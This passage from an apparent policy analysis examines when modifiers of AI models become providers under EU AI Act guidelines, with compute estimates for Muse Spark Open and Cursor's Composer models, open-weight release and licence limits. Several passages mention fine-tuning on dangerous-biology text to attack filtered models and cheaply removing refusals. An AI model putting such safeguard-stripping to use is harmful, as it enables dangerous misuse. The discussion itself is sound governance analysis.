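Section 3.3.1 of Meta's framework probably covers only Meta's own modifications, since the glossary defines Frontier AI as a model that Meta is developing. If so, the framework has no rule for versions that others modify, and Meta can address them only by anticipating them in its tests before release.

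### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

EU law can make a company that modifies someone else's model responsible for the new version, but the AI Act does not specify when. The European Commission gave its interpretation in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025; reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). Under these guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

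The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier does not know that amount and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3×10^24) for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the same four systemic-risk duties as the original developer.

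The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

Suppose someone trains Muse Spark Open on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, as much as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token, so the rule of six operations per weight per token gives:

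6 × 42 billion × 300 million ≈ 7.6×10^19 operations

If the model has systemic risk and the modifier cannot estimate how much computation Meta used for training, the threshold is about 44,000 times this amount. Reaching it would take roughly 13 trillion tokens.

Cursor's models are rare examples on the other side of the threshold. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's training therefore used about three times as much computing as the base model's. For Composer 2.5, which has the same base, Cursor puts its share at 85%, or 5.7 times the base model's. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the base model, Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion weights per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3×10^24 training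 operations.

| Modification | Operations used | Threshold | Is the modifier a provider under the one-third test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open, trained on 300 million tokens | 7.6×10^19 | 3.3×10^24 | No |
| Composer 2 | About 9×10^24 | About 1×10^24 | Yes |
| Composer 2.5 | About 1.7×10^25 | About 1×10^24 | Yes |

The figures for Cursor are rough. The token count is the same as for the earlier Kimi K2, so it may leave out later training, although that would not change the ratios. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing to generate attempts, and Cursor's percentages do not separate this from the computing used to update the weights. Even so, Composer 2 would exceed the threshold if just over a ninth of Cursor's computing counted. Cursor might also argue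 that a coding model is not general-purpose.

On these estimates, the additional training for Composer 2.5 alone used more than 10^25 operations, the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training Kimi K2.5, the original model, took fewer operations than that. A company that modifies a model can therefore take on duties that the original developer never had.

The one-third test is better at covering large companies than people who want to misuse a model, because removing a model's refusals takes so little computing. The Commission's general principle might cover the removal of refusals, since it mentions systemic risk as well as capabilities. But the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third test as the specific condition for becoming a provider. The Act's definition of a provider also requires commercial activity, which would exclude many people who upload modified models anonymously.

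The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original developer should take responsibility for smaller modifications when it assesses the model, before publishing the weights. The Commission adopted the one-third test partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of refusals.

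Hosted fine-tuning also raises the question of who modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case and says control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer keeps the weights, its customers' variants may count as its own versions of the model, and it would then have to assess their systemic risks too. Composer 2 is harder to classify because Moonshot made the base model, Cursor directed the further training, and the work ran on Fireworks' platform.

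### Moving a hosted model to open weights

Meta requires an updated preparedness report for some changes, such as a move from closed deployment to open release. This is consistent with its April report, in which Meta limited its finding of acceptable risk to Muse Spark's "deployment within Meta AI". However, Meta promises only to update the report "promptly", so outsiders may not see the update before the weights are public. Meta must still assess the remaining risk before it approves the release.

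Signatories of the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. The AI Act defines this as the first time a provider makes the model available in the EU, so a provider could argue that a hosted model is already on the market when its weights are later released. The Commission's guidelines complicate this argument because they give the first upload of a model for download as an example of placing it on the market.

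Measure 7.6 requires Signatories to update their Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. They normally have a reasonable time to do so. But if the cause is "a deliberate change to a model" and they plan to make that change available on the market, they must complete the update and a full assessment first.

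It is unclear whether publishing unchanged weights counts as a deliberate change. One argument that it does not is that the model stays the same. The European Commission gives further training, additional tools and more computation during use as examples of how a model's capabilities or affordances may change. It separately lists changes in how people use the model. The guidelines also treat a model as the same model throughout its life, from the start of its main training run.

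The argument for requiring a full assessment before a provider publishes a model's weights is that publication changes what people can do with the model. An appendix to the Code lists release strategies under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", though the heading leaves unclear whether they are affordances or another kind of source. The glossary supports the argument more clearly because it treats copies with different safeguards as different versions of the same model. A downloadable copy lacks the host's filters, so publishing the weights puts a new version on the market. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and it would make little sense to require a full assessment before a provider adds a risky tool but not before it publishes the weights.

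This second interpretation is more convincing, and Measure 4.2 of the Code leads to much the same result. A provider whose case for a hosted model depends on filters knows before publishing the weights that the case will fail for a downloadable model. The measure requires the provider to act on such foreseeable risks before publication, so it cannot publish the weights and reassess a month later.

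Publishing a model's weights might not require a new assessment if the original one already covered attackers who could retrain the model and run it without filters.

The wording puts providers that take extra care at a disadvantage. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. Further training is plainly a deliberate change to a model, so a signatory that did the same would have a weaker case that it needed no advance assessment than one that published the hosted weights unaltered. The Commission could remove the doubt by adding publication to the examples in Measure 7.6.

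Meta has not signed the Code, so the measure does not bind it. Under the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land, the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. It warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

### What licences and use policies add

Model licences set conditions for using, changing and sharing a model, and use policies often prohibit specific harmful uses. The developer of a hosted model can look for breaches in its logs and close the accounts responsible. If someone breaches the terms after downloading the weights, the developer would have to discover the breach, identify the person and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them, and winning would not delete copies held by other people.

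Cursor's use of Kimi shows how hard it can be to notice even a large company's use of a model. Kimi K2.5's licence requires attribution above a revenue threshold. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* puts the threshold at $20 million a month and Cursor's revenue at about $167 million. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi, and confirmed the connection after users found references to Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) adds that Kimi employees had examined the model. Moonshot later described Cursor's access as part of an authorised commercial partnership, so Cursor may not have breached the licence. But someone hiding a prohibited use would take more care to remove such references.

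Licences have more effect on companies that offer a model to the public. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it offers Muse Spark Open through an API. The condition mainly protects Meta's commercial interests, but Meta could also use such agreements to require these businesses to use filters and ban abusive users. Mint lists seven platforms that offer the model this way, including Groq and Together AI. Safeguards on these platforms would prevent some casual misuse, but they would not stop misuse by people who run their own copies.

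EU law allows some safety conditions in an open licence. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, and lets developers verify users before they download a model. It does not accept limits on the number of users or a requirement to buy separate commercial licences for particular uses. Muse Spark Open therefore seems not to qualify as free and open-source under the Act, though failing to qualify makes little difference if the model has systemic risk.

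A licence can also shift legal responsibility. If a developer first supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. The exclusion does not prevent people in the EU from obtaining the weights.

Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled in many countries. If it does not, a licence may work only as a contract with people who accepted its terms. Someone who got the files from a friend or a file-sharing site may never have accepted them.
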